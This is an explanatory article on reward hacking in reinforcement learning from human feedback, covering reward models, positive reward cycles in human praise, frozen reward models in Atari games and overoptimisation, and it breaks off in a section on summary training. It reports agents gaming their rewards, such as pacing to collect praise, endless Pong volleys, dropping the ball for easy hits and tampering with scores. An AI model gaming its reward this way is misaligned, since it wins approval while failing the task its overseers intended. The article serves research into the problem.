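# Reward hacking in learning from human feedback: how agents find unanticipated behaviour that earns approval

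## What is reward hacking when the reward comes from people?

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an agent a high reward while doing badly at the task its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a game-playing program, a robot, a chatbot) tries things out and shifts towards whatever brought it more reward. In the textbook case, a designer writes the reward as a formula, but the reward can also come from people. Researchers have trained agents this way since at least 2001, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). A later form of the method became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

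Researchers began using human feedback to train agents partly because good reward formulas are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function would capture the task only roughly. A person who couldn't write a better function can still recognise a well-scrambled egg. Human feedback was therefore proposed partly as a way to prevent reward hacking, and it does help. But an agent trained this way learns whatever earns a person's approval, and it can earn approval without achieving the goal, just as it can with a formula's reward.

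### Policy, reward and return

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, the policy picks out one action or gives a probability to each. Training changes the policy so as to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much less:

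return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. When γ is close to 1, later rewards count heavily. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9, and to 100 when γ is 0.99.

Training compares policies by their total reward rather than judging each action separately. A policy can therefore accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which makes the method good at games and at walking. But the total doesn't reflect what the designer or teacher meant by the rewards, so a policy that collects small rewards endlessly can score higher than one that earns a single large reward for finishing the job.

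### What people actually give

The most direct kind of feedback is praise and punishment while the agent acts. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with praise and treats on one side and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other. People train real dogs this way, and it comes naturally. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam and colleagues (2019) point out that trainers praise correct behaviour less and less as the learner settles into it, whereas a reward formula rewards it every time.

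Live feedback is also hard to collect and use. Trainers react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the algorithm has to work out which action their feedback refers to. Modern agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to rate live. Kaufmann and colleagues note that even a patient trainer will struggle to give consistent numbers from one hour to the next.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared. Each response took three to five seconds on average. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. For chatbots, people compare written answers rather than clips. *Training language models to follow instructions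 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors, whose work included ranking different answers to the same request. Comparing is easier than scoring because people can judge each option against the other. But a comparison carries very little information. It shows which answer someone preferred, but not whether they preferred it for its accuracy, length or tone.

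Users of a finished product can also teach it by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by attaching a heart to a message they like, though they often don't think of themselves as teachers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people gave to roughly 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. Such clicks are numerous and come from the people the product is for, but they are unreliable evidence of quality. Meta's researchers found in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) that users tend to click thumbs-up when a conversation is ending and full of pleasantries.

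### From comparisons to a reward model

Human time is scarce, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a teacher would judge a piece of behaviour and stands in for the teacher during training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three connected processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and training the policy against it.

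The fitting needs a small trick. The reward model has to output a number, but teachers who make comparisons never supply one. Something must connect numbers to choices, and the standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(teacher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip or answer A. If A and B have equal totals, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A leads by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

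Fitting then runs as follows.

1. The reward model scores both members of a pair that a teacher has compared. For video clips it scores each moment and adds up the scores.
2. The formula turns the gap between the two totals into a predicted probability for each choice.
3. The training program compares the prediction with what the teacher chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the model put 73% on A, the penalty is 0.31 when the teacher chose A and 1.31 when the teacher chose B.
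4. The program adjusts the model's parameters a little to lower the penalty, which means raising the winner's total relative to the loser's. It then repeats the process over the whole collection of pairs.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 5 to every total changes nothing, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero. They also allowed for human error by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from passing 95%, however far apart the two scores are. Some allowance is realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported significant disagreement even among labelers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent.

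A reward model is simpler to fit when people click on single answers, because it doesn't have to compare pairs. Han and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart, given the conversation. They then combined that probability, as a reward, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Once the reward model has been fitted, the agent is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent acts or answers, the reward model scores the result, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. Most methods for language models also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The reward model can score any number of attempts that no person will ever see. Designers choose how often to collect new human feedback, and a reward model that gets none while the agent trains against it is called frozen. Christiano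 and colleagues collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and trained the agent at the same time, so contractors kept comparing new behaviour as the agent learned. Ouyang and colleagues first taught their model to imitate answers written by people, then fitted a reward model, then trained against it. They could repeat the last two steps, but most of their comparisons came from models at the imitation stage.

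Chatbot developers still use the procedure, but now combine it with other methods. The November 2026 edition of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of the later stages of training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. The grader is whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a reward model or a program.

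### What counts as reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" became established after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. If it is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, because a busy cleaner uses a lot, it can pour the bottle down the drain. The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure which tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it when someone makes the measure a target.

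Each of these stories involves two rewards. The proxy reward is the signal the agent trains on, and the intended reward is what the teacher or designer wants, written as if it could be scored. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does badly by the intended reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalised this by calling a proxy hackable when some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the intended one. Related terms are used loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and "reward overoptimization" as synonyms or near relations. Overoptimisation is better kept as a separate term for training against a proxy past the point where the intended reward starts to fall.

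Reward hacking can be hard to identify when the reward comes from people. Anyone can see whether a robot has cleaned an office, but a chatbot's developers often have no evidence of what the teacher wanted except the teacher's ratings, and the accuracy of those ratings is what's in doubt. To establish that an agent has hacked its reward, a researcher needs a second measure, such as a slower and better-informed judge, an answer key, or a game's true score, hidden from the agent during training.

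Reward hacking is different from an ordinary failure to learn. A robot that bumps into desks and cleans nothing scores low on both the proxy reward and the intended one, and more practice or a better algorithm may fix it. The robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing mess gets a perfect proxy reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute reward hacking to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, and they warn that a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed. RLHF complicates this distinction because the reward model is itself learned. An ordinary learning failure, such as getting the teacher's standards wrong after too few examples, can leave errors in the reward model that the policy then exploits.

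Reward hacking is harder to separate from tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, such as by overwriting the memory that stores its score. Amodei and colleagues counted tampering as a form of reward hacking, under the older name "wireheading". Skalse and colleagues also treat it as a special case, and consider the usual contrast between tampering and gaming imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other bad action. The contrast is still useful when a machine computes the reward, because a robot that closes its eyes to dirt hasn't interfered with the scoring, unlike one that edits its score. It is less clear when people give the reward, because their minds are part of the process that produces it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that can please its users either by giving good directions, which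 serves the preferences they started with, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which does not.

### Where the signal and the intention can part

Between what a teacher wants and what an agent learns there are four places for things to go wrong.

- The teacher's rewards may not add up to the goal, because trainers offer praise as a comment on what they have just seen, as MacGlashan and colleagues argue, while the algorithm treats it as a quantity to accumulate.
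- The reward model may copy the teacher imperfectly, above all on behaviour unlike anything in its training data, which is where Wang and colleagues expect strong optimisation to push the policy.
- The teacher may not see all that happened, and so may approve of an appearance, such as a robot hand that only seems to be grasping an object.
- The teacher may see everything relevant and still approve of the wrong thing, for what the training rewards, as Casper and colleagues stress, is a favourable evaluation and not actual merit.

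A reward model that predicted the teacher's every judgement would remove the copying errors but not the other three problems. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own results. The same pool of labelers had trained their language models and then graded them, so good grades showed that the models had fitted those people's ratings, but not that the ratings captured what the researchers cared about.

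## How can praise for every correct step teach the wrong behaviour?

A dog owner wants Fido to come into the house by the garden path without trampling the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit whenever he moves along the path towards the door. Ho, Cushman and colleagues use this example in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) to show how sensible praise can go wrong. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean he is going the right way, he will end up in the house. But if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he should walk towards the door, turn back, and walk towards it again. He earns nothing for walking back, but it lets him earn more biscuits on the next approach, whereas going inside would end the supply.

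Researchers call a loop like this a positive reward cycle, or positive circuit, meaning a series of actions that returns to its start with a net gain in reward. Each biscuit correctly rewards a move the owner wants, but reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns a high total reward, and repeating the loop keeps adding to that total.

### When does the loop pay?

Suppose the owner also scolds. Each step forward, including the last one into the house, pays 1, and each step back costs 0.5. Entering the house ends the episode, which means that this attempt is over and can earn nothing more. Fido is one step from the door. Going in pays 1. Stepping back and forward forever pays

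−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

The loop wins when this is more than 1, which happens once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.82.

| Discount factor γ | Going in | Pacing, when a step back costs 0.5 | Pacing, when a step back costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | −0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.62 | −0.50 |

So the same biscuits and scoldings train a short-sighted dog to go in and a far-sighted one to stay out. A bigger prize for entering the house would help, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be worth about 25 ordinary biscuits. At γ = 1 no prize is big enough, because the total reward from the loop grows without limit.

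Raising the penalty for a backward step to 1 removes the loop, as the last column shows. But a penalty as large as the reward works here only because Fido has to go back the way he came. The yard in Ho and colleagues' experiments is a grid of nine tiles. The path runs up the left side and along the top to the house in the far corner, and the garden fills the other four tiles. A dog can go up twice and right once along the path, down twice through the garden, then left to where it started. Four of those six moves are correct, three along the path and one out of the garden. At 1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one, the dog earns 2 every lap.

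### Rewards that cancel around any loop

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard cure in 1999, under the name potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. In their scheme the designer gives every state a number, its potential, written Φ. For Fido, the potential could be minus the number of steps left to the door, so that it rises to zero as he goes in. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

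F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, this is the change in potential. The changes add up to zero when the agent returns to its starting point, just as a hill walker's climbs and descents cancel out on a round trip. On a straight path, the change is 1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back, which is why the higher penalty worked. No potential could produce the garden's rewards, because they add up to 2 around a lap.

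When γ is below 1, the potentials cancel over the whole return. Each state's potential after the first enters the sum twice, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two terms equal in size. Only the starting state's potential is left, so the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

If Fido is again one step from the door and γ = 0.9, going in earns him 0 − (−1) = 1. A step back gives 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and the step forward again gives 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Pacing forever is worth (−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1 − 0.81) = 1, the same as going in. The extra rewards give him no reason to prefer either, so any separate reward for being in the house makes going in the better choice. Shaping of this kind can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

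A designer who writes rewards as a formula can follow this rule, but a person giving live praise would have to penalise every backward step by the right amount. That amount depends on the agent's discount factor, which the person probably doesn't know about.

### What happens to human praise as agents become more far-sighted

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone tested how agents with different discount factors respond to real people's praise. They started from their own method, TAMER, which fits a reward model to a person's key presses and spreads the credit for each press over the last few moments to allow for slow reactions. In each state, TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It ignores future rewards, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

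To study agents that do look ahead, they built VI-TAMER. It learns the same reward model but adds value iteration, a standard procedure for working out the best return available from every state. For each state s, the procedure repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions, of [predicted human reward + γV(next state)]

The value estimate V(s) starts at zero and approaches the best possible return from state s with repeated updates. VI-TAMER updated every state about 40 times between moves, so the agent was nearly always following the best policy for the rewards its teacher had given so far. If it failed at the task, the cause was the goal of maximising those rewards rather than poor learning.

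*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes an experiment in which online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Workers pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. Each worker's robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

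The robots did steadily worse as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was far too large to be chance, even though each setting had only seven to ten teachers. Knox and Stone found that 35 of the 42 reward models had at least one positive circuit. With γ = 1, each of those 35 agents would have earned the most reward by never reaching the water.

Their explanation is that people praise more than they punish. In data from their earlier studies, 45 of 46 teachers had given more reward than punishment in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Some of these teachers gave mostly praise even though their agents played Tetris very badly. When reward is plentiful, some loop of actions is likely to earn more reward than punishment, and reaching the goal stops the agent from earning any more.

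Teachers in the maze experiment adapted somewhat. Everyone with a γ = 0 agent gave more reward than punishment, while most teachers at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. One teacher with a γ = 0.9 agent remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. At each value of γ, the agents that never reached the water were the ones whose teachers were most generous. But punishing more than rewarding didn't reliably solve the problem, since half of the teachers who did so had still created a positive circuit.

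The maze experiment is harder to interpret because teachers facing different agents gave different feedback. A companion experiment held the feedback fixed. Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had already taught TAMER to play mountain car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents on each model at a range of discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, a car that never reached the top within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models did the same.

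All 19 also collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the proxy reward went up while performance at the real task collapsed. The γ = 1 agents drove well at first, for longer with some models than with others, and then quickly became useless. A designer who stopped watching early would have seen nothing wrong. However, the 19 people had been teaching a short-sighted agent, and they might have praised a far-sighted one differently. The maze experiment doesn't have this weakness, and its results point the same way.

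These findings also explained a pattern that nobody had pointed out. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a formula supplies the reward. Those who used human reward had mostly chosen lower values, such as 0.7 or 0.75, or had combined a high value with time steps so short that reward one second away counted for only 13% of its full value. They had apparently found settings that worked without identifying why.

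### Making the goal a way to earn more

The loop earns more reward than the goal because reaching the goal ends the episode. Instead of making the agent short-sighted, a designer can let the rewards continue after the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment, changing only what happened when the agent reached the water. The agent then experienced a move straight back to the start, as if the task had never ended.

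The same change works for Fido. If entering the house puts him back at the start of the path, he can keep stepping forward forever, earning 1 for each step. At γ = 0.9 this is worth 10, while pacing by the door is still worth 2.11. More generally, in a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a teacher who is equally generous with every reward does no harm.

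The continuing version, tested with 20 to 23 teachers in each group, largely removed the effect of the discount factor. Agents with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 succeeded at similar rates, and the 0.99 group had the highest rate. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of an agent learning far-sightedly from live human reward.

After training, they also blocked the best route just below the goal to test whether the successful agents could find another way round. Nine of the 19 agents trained with γ = 0.99 did, but none of the short-sighted agents trained with γ below 0.9 did. In another test, they started the agents from ten squares off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from every one. A short-sighted agent learns which move its teacher likes in each square, so it has little to guide it off its usual route, whereas a far-sighted agent can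 learn where the goal is. Some of the difference may have come from how much of the maze each agent had already explored.

The continuing version helped much less when the agent couldn't work out the best policy for the whole maze. Most practical algorithms can't do that in a large task and mainly update the states near the agent. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested an agent of this kind, again with γ = 0.99. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that generous praise was again responsible. Unvisited squares keep their starting value of zero, while praise raises the value of the squares around the agent, so the agent has an incentive to stay where it is.

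Knox and Stone then added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was, so that punishing everything would drive the agent into the pit. The continuing version with full planning again did best. But when the task ended at the pit or the water, the agent with the weaker planner succeeded significantly more often than the agent with the stronger one. They guess that the weaker planner was worse at finding the positive circuits, which can be an advantage when the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

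They advised making agents short-sighted for now and treating far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as the aim of further research. They also warned that different keys, instructions or tasks might give different results. Short-sighted training has since been proposed as a remedy for reward hacking in language models.

### Do people notice the loop and fix it?

Knox and Stone showed that human feedback often contains positive reward cycles, which a learner can repeat to keep collecting reward. This could mean that people are bad at giving incentives, or that they aren't trying to give incentives. Ho and colleagues designed their experiments to find out which. People who mean their rewards as incentives would be expected to avoid these cycles, or at least remove them once a learner starts repeating them, while people who mean their rewards as comments would have no reason to, because the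 cycles would be harmless.

The researchers first asked 39 online participants to rate 24 single moves around the nine-tile yard, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. Participants also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to nothing at all. Thirty-two of them thought, for example, that a dog would accept two scoldings to get three lots of praise. The researchers used each participant's answers to count the cycles of moves whose combined feedback a dog would find worthwhile, and 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one. The six-move lap through the garden earned 1.20 on average, on a scale where the best treat was worth 1.

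The researchers also tested whether the slider itself was responsible for the cycles, since scolding and praise are forms of speech and may have made people think of commenting. They gave 40 people a scale of purely physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale made up only of words. Most people in both groups created cycles, 36 with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one.

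Rating unconnected moves isn't much like teaching, so the next experiments had people train a single dog over several simulated days. The dog followed a script and improved regardless of what the participants did. In one version, it walked the lap through the garden after two days of perfect behaviour, and the lap still earned 0.67 on average. In a longer version, the lap came after seven perfect days and earned 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. This result is the weakest point in the case that people ignore incentives, because it shows that praise fades as a learner improves and, given enough time, may fade until a cycle earns nothing. But the participants were still praising the intermediate steps on that day, at 0.43 on average, so other loops could still earn positive feedback overall.

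The most direct test used simulated dogs that actually learned from the feedback, although in one of its three studies the learner was a simulated four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud into the carpet. Each study had 180 participants, and each participant trained a learner that ran one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct. Participants had ten simulated days to train the learner and expected a bonus if it later performed well on its own, so they had a motive to correct their methods.

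All the agents learned to stay on the path. Those that read feedback as a sign usually went on to finish the task. The reward-maximisers mostly did not, and often walked up and down the path collecting praise. In all three studies, teachers did not reduce their praise for the intermediate steps any more when an agent was exploiting it than when it wasn't. In one study, they gave slightly more praise to the agents that were best at exploiting it.

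Simulated teachers who rewarded only the final step into the house, and punished steps backwards or into the garden, eventually taught every algorithm, so the task itself was not too hard. As in the maze with the pit, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the less success people had in training it.

### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate which actions are right, and expect the learner to work out what they mean. Their alternative learner does this with Bayes' rule. It considers every policy that the teacher might have in mind and asks how likely the feedback would be under each one:

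P(policy | feedback so far) ∝ P(policy) × the product, over all steps, of P(feedback on that step | policy)

In the tested version, the learner treats full praise as about 7.4 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. Suppose it starts out undecided about whether "forward" is correct on some tile. Praise raises the probability to 88% the first time and 98% the second. More praise would barely change that, so the learner gains nothing by going back for it. Silence leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fido would conclude that forward is correct on every tile of the path, and walk into the house.

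The experiments support this reading over the idea that people give rewards as quantities to maximise, at least in this setting. But not everyone gave the signals this learner expects. Of the 39 people who rated single moves, 15 rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as predicted. Another 16 seemed to be rating the tiles rather than the moves, because they praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the way to the house.

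The yard is also very small, and the participants were online workers teaching cartoon dogs and a cartoon child. Nobody told them that some learners were reward-maximisers, and a warning might have changed how they taught. The researchers leave open whether parents create positive reward cycles that real children exploit. But they note that people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make the same mistake, which suggests that inexperience is not the whole explanation.

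### Praise as a comparison

Ho and colleagues' alternative learner is designed on the assumption that a given action on a given tile is either correct or not. But MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner has been behaving. In their virtual dog experiment, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route in its last episode. Before that, some dogs had walked straight through the forbidden green squares, some had already been taking the roundabout route, and some had been taking the best route.

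On average, people praised the first step of the roundabout route when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and scolded the dog for it otherwise. On the scale from −50 to 50, the step earned an average of 9.8 when the dog had been behaving badly, −18.3 when the dog had been taking that route all along, and −10.8 when the dog had been taking the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

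A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the return from behaving as usual throughout. Their difference, the advantage, therefore measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current habit. Suppose three actions would lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about 1 if the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 if it nearly always takes the best. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as it becomes routine, which fits the fading of praise in Ho and colleagues' longer experiments. Boredom could also make a teacher's praise fade, but it wouldn't make the teacher scold an action they used to praise.

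Their algorithm, COACH, uses this idea. Positive feedback makes the recent action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, by an amount that depends on the feedback's strength. COACH doesn't store the feedback as a fixed reward for that action, so later feedback can reverse the change without contradiction.

TAMER stores an estimate of what each action is worth, and this can go wrong even though TAMER never looks ahead. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot to stay still near a pink ball, using a burst of rapid rewards, and separately taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward, because one reward was less than the earlier burst and TAMER had lowered its estimate of what staying still was worth. With COACH, any reward for staying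 still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. This was more a demonstration than a test, because the robot's teacher was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked.

### How should an agent take praise?

These results are all evidence against adding up praise like points, but they support different alternatives. Knox and Stone's experiments support either ignoring future praise or letting the agent keep earning it after finishing the task. Ho and colleagues' results support treating praise as evidence of what the teacher wants. The dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues suggests that praise is evidence of improvement, so the agent has to interpret it in light of its own recent behaviour.

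The last two proposals can conflict. Suppose a teacher praises a clumsy dog for taking the detour. An agent that reads praise as "this is the correct action" will become confident that the teacher wants the detour, and will need a lot of scolding to change its mind. An agent that reads it as "this is better than what you were doing" will adopt the detour for now and expect the standard to rise. But the comparison depends on the teacher's impression of how the agent usually behaves, which may be wrong, especially if the teacher has seen only a few attempts.

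Neither reading works well for the 16 people who praised every step onto the path. Taken one at a time, their comments count as praise for walking both towards the house and away from it. To learn the task from these people, an agent would have to recognise that they were judging its position, not its direction.

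## What happens when an agent trains against a learned copy of human judgement?

With a reward model, nobody has to reward the agent at every step, which avoids some of the problems with live human feedback. But the model is fitted to a small sample of behaviour, and the agent will try many things outside that sample and earn the most reward for whatever the model overrates.

A reward model is most accurate on behaviour similar to what people labelled. Training changes the agent's behaviour, so the model has to extrapolate, and it will underrate some of the new behaviour and overrate some of it. The agent drops what the model underrates and repeats what it overrates. If no new labels arrive, nothing corrects the overrating, and the agent can settle on that behaviour.

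Choosing the highest score favours overrated behaviour even when the errors are random. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the predicted score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Measured from the average,

expected true quality = predicted score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

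where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, an answer with a predicted score of 2 is worth 1 on average. Half of the apparent gain is luck.

In this simple case, however, a higher predicted score still means higher expected quality, so more training may improve quality less than predicted but won't reduce it. True quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the agent moves away from the labelled behaviour. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the agent will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

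### Pong without winning

Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks from comparisons of short clips, without access to the score. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen and hid the signals that a life or a game had ended, because those also give away information about the task. For each game, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips. Requests for comparisons became less frequent as training went on but never stopped.

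The researchers then removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

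Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's later play led to situations that the early clips didn't cover. A beginner at Pong presumably misses often and rarely wins a point, so its clips would contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little about winning. In an endless volley, the agent never misses but never wins a point either. Anyone watching would have seen the problem within a minute, but in this version people had stopped giving feedback. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

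### Nine games with a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied the problem in nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained against a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The largest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main training and the rest spread over 50 million steps. In most runs, a program replaced the human teacher and preferred whichever clip had earned more points. The researchers measured success by the game score, which was hidden from the agents.

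To test frozen reward models, they took the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had developed alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the real score collapsed.

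Ibarz and colleagues attribute these exploits to errors in when the model predicts reward. Over 1,000 steps, the predicted reward generally matched the points the agent had earned, but over 25 steps the match was looser. A comparison of two clips doesn't show which moment made one clip better. If the model also rewards the moments just before a scoring event, for example, an agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly without ever scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also rare, so many pairs of clips contain none and the model learns little from them.

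A reward model that had trained one agent well could fail with the next, probably also because its labels came from the first agent's play. The labels corrected the loopholes that agent had found, but the second agent started from scratch and could find others.

### When the labels were the problem

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method with human contractors. Agents trained on the contractors' feedback did about as well as those trained on the program's feedback in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Careless mistakes, which affected 5% to 10% of the labels, made little difference except in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that the contractors tried to guide the agent, although they were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

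In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could therefore sometimes earn more reward by repeatedly dropping the ball, because play restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which the game's own scoring does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless instead of exploring.

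This kind of guidance can also help. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the driving game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score.

Even labels based on the score can train the wrong behaviour. In Seaquest, a submarine game, no agent learned to surface. Because the agents received no signal that a game had ended, the researchers had set the labelling program to treat the end of a game as a small penalty. An agent that stayed underwater had more time to shoot enemies, which more than made up for the penalty.

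### How far does continuing feedback help?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They conclude that keeping a person in the training loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. If the agent starts to exploit a loophole, clips of the exploit appear in the comparisons, the person ranks them lower, and the reward model changes accordingly.

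Correcting the agent through continuing feedback has limits. In most of the runs, the "teacher" was a program that knew the true score and never made a mistake. Even with continuing feedback, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. The teacher also has to see an exploit to correct it. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's play, in clips chosen at random, so an exploit had to become fairly common before the teacher was likely to see it. Human labels arrived in batches about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps between batches.

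The Pong agent that dropped the ball was receiving continuing feedback. Its reward model had learned what the contractors rewarded, but they were rewarding the wrong behaviour. New labels can correct errors in a reward model's copy of the teacher's judgement, but they can't correct errors in the judgement itself.

### Summaries that people liked less and less

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the same effect in language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They fitted reward models to people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained several policies against an early version of the reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters.

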